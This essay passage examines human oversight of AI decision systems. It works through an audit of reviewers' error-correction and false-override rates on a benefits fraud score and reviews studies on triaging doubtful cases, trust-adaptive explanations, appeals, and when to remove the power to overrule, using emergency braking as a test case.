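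Laux has argued elsewhere that institutions should build distrust of the overseers into either arrangement. Overseers may lack skill or have bad incentives, like an auditor who goes easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. Laux takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies make trust safer by preparing for bad officials. Citizens can risk trusting a government more when they can vote it out or take it to court.

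Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. An institution should justify its form of oversight, ideally with evidence that it works. It should rotate auditors, let groups make some decisions, limit the powers of each overseeing body, allow people to challenge failed oversight, and publish how the oversight operates and performs. The principles mainly concern public bodies, though companies could adopt them.

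The case for the first of these is strong, because people seem to trust a system more at first if they hear that a human is involved, whether or not that human improves the decisions. The others have drawbacks. Rotation removes auditors just as they gain experience. Group decisions take more staff, and the gain in accuracy depends on members making different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three start from the same AI recommendation, their errors will overlap and the gain will be smaller.

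Laux directs distrust at the people who check AI. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to users and treats some distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy.

### An audit of 10,000 decisions

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether its reviewers improve a fraud score. A careful check of a random sample suggests that 500 of the score's 10,000 decisions are wrong. The agency mixes in test cases whose right answers it already knows, and gives some of them a wrong output. The reviewers overrule 40 per cent of the wrong outputs (*h* = 0.40) and 3 per cent of the correct ones (*f* = 0.03).

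If the reviewers check every decision, they correct 200 of the 500 errors but wrongly change 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions. If the agency instead sends them only the 2,000 decisions with the least certain scores, and these contain 400 of the errors, they correct 160 errors and wrongly change 48 of the 1,600 correct decisions.

| Policy | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
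|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Review all 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Review the 2,000 least certain | 160 | 48 | 388 |

The same reviewers lower accuracy under one policy and raise it under the other. Their ratio of *h* to *f* is about 13, so they improve accuracy only where more than about 7 per cent of outputs are wrong. The error rate is above that threshold among the doubtful cases (20 per cent) and below it among the rest (1.25 per cent).

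The calculation assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same in the doubtful cases, but reviewers may do worse there, because a case that is hard for the software may also be hard for a person. If they still caught 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly overruled 10 per cent of the correct outputs, they would correct 160 and spoil 160, so the number of errors would not change. They might instead do better, because they would have a fifth as many files and could spend five times as long on each. The agency should therefore plant test cases among the doubtful ones and measure both rates again.

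The audit also needs many planted cases. If *f* is measured at 3 per cent on 300 correct cases, its true value could easily be 1 or 5 per cent, which is the difference between a good reviewer and a harmful one. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because if they are too obvious, reviewers will look better than they are.

Reviewing the other 8,000 decisions would correct 40 errors but overturn 237 correct decisions, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about six times as bad as a wrong overruling. That could be true for an agency whose errors might leave an honest claimant without rent money, provided that the wrong overrulings mostly result in payments to people who weren't entitled to them.

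### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The best real-world evidence for concentrating human effort comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

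Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent under the standard procedure, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. It also reduced the radiologists' workload. The headline claim that AI reduced interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is less certain. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial did show that AI was not much worse on this measure, which is what it was designed to test.

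A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it doesn't show that cases the AI is confident about can go without human review. The AI both sorted the images and helped radiologists detect cancers, so some of the improvement may have come from the help with detection.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested leaving people out of decisions. Participants judged whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, and it did significantly better than full automation.

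That advantage shrinks as models improve. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. An organisation that designed its review process around an old model should therefore repeat its audit after an upgrade.

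Human oversight can also begin with nearly everything under review and relax gradually. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) use experts' judgements of selected outputs to decide which later outputs can be released without review, while keeping errors among those below a set limit. On questions about financial documents, the share released without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent as experts judged more outputs, and about 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. The method takes up experts' time at the start, and about three quarters of the answers still needed a human at the end.

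Concentrating review on selected cases may also make the job more bearable. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as making sure borderline cases got a fair grade.

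But the agency should still check a random sample of the confident cases, and the people affected should still be able to appeal. In the audit, 100 errors remain among the 8,000 decisions that nobody reviews. Without these safeguards, a fault that makes the score confidently wrong would never reach a reviewer.

### Judging first and showing uncertainty

Reviewers who see the AI's answer before forming their own may stop thinking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people suspended judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. A reviewer who would have said "I don't know" without the advice ought to ask for more information.

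Asking people to judge first doesn't remove the influence of the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed samples, then revised their assessments after seeing an AI's. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so an expert who first estimated 20 and then saw an AI estimate of 40 would typically settle near 30. The influence was stronger under time pressure.

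A reviewer who moves halfway from their first judgement towards the AI's answer may be acting sensibly if the AI is good. The main advantage of recording the first judgement is that the organisation can later compare it with the AI's answer and the final decision, and learn whether the reviewer's changes of mind helped. But judging first takes longer, and Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it forces them to think about a case for themselves.

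A less time-consuming approach is to tell reviewers how confident the AI is. In the fact-checking experiment, people who made every decision themselves did significantly better when they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. A three-level signal worked about as well. But when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference. This suggests giving reviewers only the doubtful cases and having them judge each one before seeing the AI's answer. They would lose little information and spend the extra time where errors are common.

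All of this depends on the AI's confidence being a useful guide to whether it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. But when a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence predicted whether it was right hardly better than chance. A confidence score can look accurate overall because it is high on easy questions that everyone gets right. An organisation should check how accurate the score is when its staff disagree with the system, since that is when they need it.

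Another approach limits how far a person can disagree with the system. The system produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the list has only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that on some tasks this is more accurate than letting people choose any answer. But a person who sees that every answer on the list is wrong can't say so unless the organisation gives her another way to report it.

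### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

Explanations often make people follow an AI more without helping them tell when it is right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving people different explanations depending on how much they trusted the AI. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

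Trust affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. All the doctors had made their own diagnosis first, which is further evidence that judging first isn't enough.

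The researchers then had the AI argue for its answer when trust was below 5 and give reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In those cases, the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and raised accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The results below are for cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

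| Measure | Same behaviour throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These effects are large, but they come from small groups of 20 or 30 people. The method also needs information that workplaces rarely have. Participants learned the right answer after every problem and reported their trust each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, their estimates were too inaccurate to reliably identify when trust was high or low.

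A deeper problem with using trust as the trigger is that high or low trust may be justified. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, giving users reasons to doubt it would mostly lead them to reject correct answers. If a system is bad, users are right to distrust it, but this design would respond by giving them more reasons to accept its answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest acting on whether trust matches the system's trustworthiness, which would be better but requires knowing how trustworthy the system is. They also warn against using such methods to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

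Making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before answering also reduced their acceptance of wrong answers. This simpler measure avoids some of the difficulties above because a pause gives people time to think without arguing for either side. By contrast, a false message that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust.

### Making it safe to overrule

A reviewer may spot an error and still let it through because contradicting the system is risky for her. Sterz and colleagues point out that if people have to file a report whenever they override an output, some will accept outputs they would otherwise override. But having to explain an override can make people more careful, so dropping the reports altogether might be a mistake.

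The agency can avoid discouraging reviewers from overruling the score, without adding paperwork, by choosing at random which decisions they must explain. In the audit, reviewers of the 2,000 doubtful cases would overrule 208 outputs. Asking them to explain about one decision in ten, whether or not they had followed the score, would produce about as many reports as asking them to explain every overruling. Reviewers would then be as likely to have to explain following a wrong output as overruling a correct one.

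Rewards can help too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI's advice and improved their results. Many organisations instead reward staff for the number of cases they close, which the software's maker usually can't change. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the European law's focus on the makers of AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

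Protection from blame shouldn't mean that nobody is responsible. If an overseer of university admissions uses the power to overrule to mark down applicants because of their race, the university needs to find out. It can look for patterns across many decisions and use planted cases to measure each reviewer's *h* and *f*. Both methods are fairer than punishing a reviewer after a single overruling goes badly wrong.

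Having real power also seems to affect whether people feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw, correctly, a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An organisation that wants its overseers to take responsibility has to give them a meaningful choice.

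### Appeals that change the system

Someone other than the original decision-maker should review an appeal, preferably reading the file before seeing the score. A second person is less likely to defend the original decision and may notice something the first one missed. This case for independence is based mostly on reasoning, because the experiments with job seekers and borrowers measured how attractive or fair an appeal seemed, not how often reviewers were right.

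An independent reviewer can also help before a decision takes effect. Suppose the agency's staff can't overrule the score but can refer a case to a colleague. If they check the 2,000 doubtful cases, they refer 160 wrong outputs and 48 correct ones. If the colleague overturns 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the correct ones, that corrects 128 errors and reverses about 2 correct decisions, leaving 374 wrong decisions instead of 388. This takes only 208 extra reviews. However, the example assumes the colleague is a much better judge than the first reviewers, and the agency would have to check that such people exist.

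Successful appeals should lead to changes in the system. If ten claimants win because the score counted the same income twice, the agency should search its records for everyone else affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to complain. It could also commit in advance to a rule, such as suspending all similar decisions after five successful appeals with the same cause until someone has investigated. Without such a rule, officials can treat each successful appeal as an isolated mistake.

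However, appeals give a biased count of a system's errors. Suppose a system wrongs 50 people in each of two towns, and 60 per cent appeal in the town with a legal advice centre but only 10 per cent in the other. If every appeal succeeds, the agency sees 30 errors in the first town and 5 in the second. Adjusting the score to match would mainly help people who already had access to legal advice. Reviewing a random sample of decisions costs more but avoids this bias.

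### When can an organisation remove the power to overrule?

Removing people's power to overrule a system can be justified if they can't react in time, or if tests show that their interventions do more harm than good when each kind of mistake is weighted by its seriousness. A vendor's claim that its system is very accurate isn't enough, because it gives no information about *h* and *f*.

Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether pilots should always be able to override automation. Airbus has favoured "hard" automation, which can prevent a pilot from taking the aircraft beyond certain limits, while Boeing has favoured "soft" automation, which the pilot can override. Aircraft of both kinds have flown for decades, so neither approach is obviously reckless. But both companies must also satisfy regulators who test aircraft and investigate accidents.

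An organisation that removes people's power to overrule an AI system has to replace what that power provided. Overruling stops individual errors. If nobody can overrule a decision in time, the people harmed need an appeal afterwards, or compensation if the decision can't be reversed. Overruling also reveals faults in the system. Without it, the organisation has to find them through outside testing before use and monitoring during use. Finally, overruling gives people some control, which they might regain through an opt-out or settings they choose beforehand.

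Baum and Laux call control through settings chosen in advance "anticipatory oversight", and think it may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. Gaube and colleagues likewise suggest that systems of many agents may need limits built in before deployment. Such limits work only against dangers that someone has foreseen, so people still have to inspect what the system did and revise the limits.

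### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a good test of these substitutes because it is in everyday use and acts within seconds. If the car's sensors detect an obstacle and the driver doesn't react, the car brakes by itself. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (about 14 metres a second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 1.7 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to realise that the car is braking for no reason can't intervene until it has slowed to about 7 kilometres an hour. In many cars she could still cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but this is of little use when the car has almost stopped.

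Independent testers such as Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, can test well for failures to brake by repeatedly driving a car at a dummy pedestrian. The opposite error, braking for no reason, is much harder to test for because it is rare. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than once in 100,000 kilometres takes about 300,000 kilometres without a single case. No test track is suited to that, but 1,000 cars that each cover 40 kilometres a day would drive that far in about a week. Dealing with this error therefore requires monitoring cars on the road, with a record of each braking event and a regulator who can order a repair.

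An appeal cannot reverse a collision, so compensation has to take its place. It should cover a driver who runs into the back of a car that stopped without cause. That driver needs access to the braking record to make a claim, but the manufacturer may hold it, as Fujitsu held Horizon's records.

Opting out is more problematic when a system also protects other people. Baum and Laux use emergency braking as an example of anticipatory oversight, in which a driver might adjust the system's sensitivity, perhaps within legal limits. This gives the driver some say but pedestrians none. If the driver turns the system off because false alarms annoy her, pedestrians lose protection without knowing it. A legal minimum setting therefore seems justified, even though it restricts the driver's choice.

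With these substitutes in place, the case for letting the car brake without waiting for a human is strong. That case doesn't apply to a benefits agency that wants to stop its caseworkers from overruling a fraud score. A payment decision can usually wait a day for someone to check it, and the agency can't test beforehand how the score will treat next year's claimants. The agency would have to use the other justification and show through an audit that its caseworkers make the decisions worse. In the worked example, it could show this for the 8,000 confident decisions but not the 2,000 doubtful ones.
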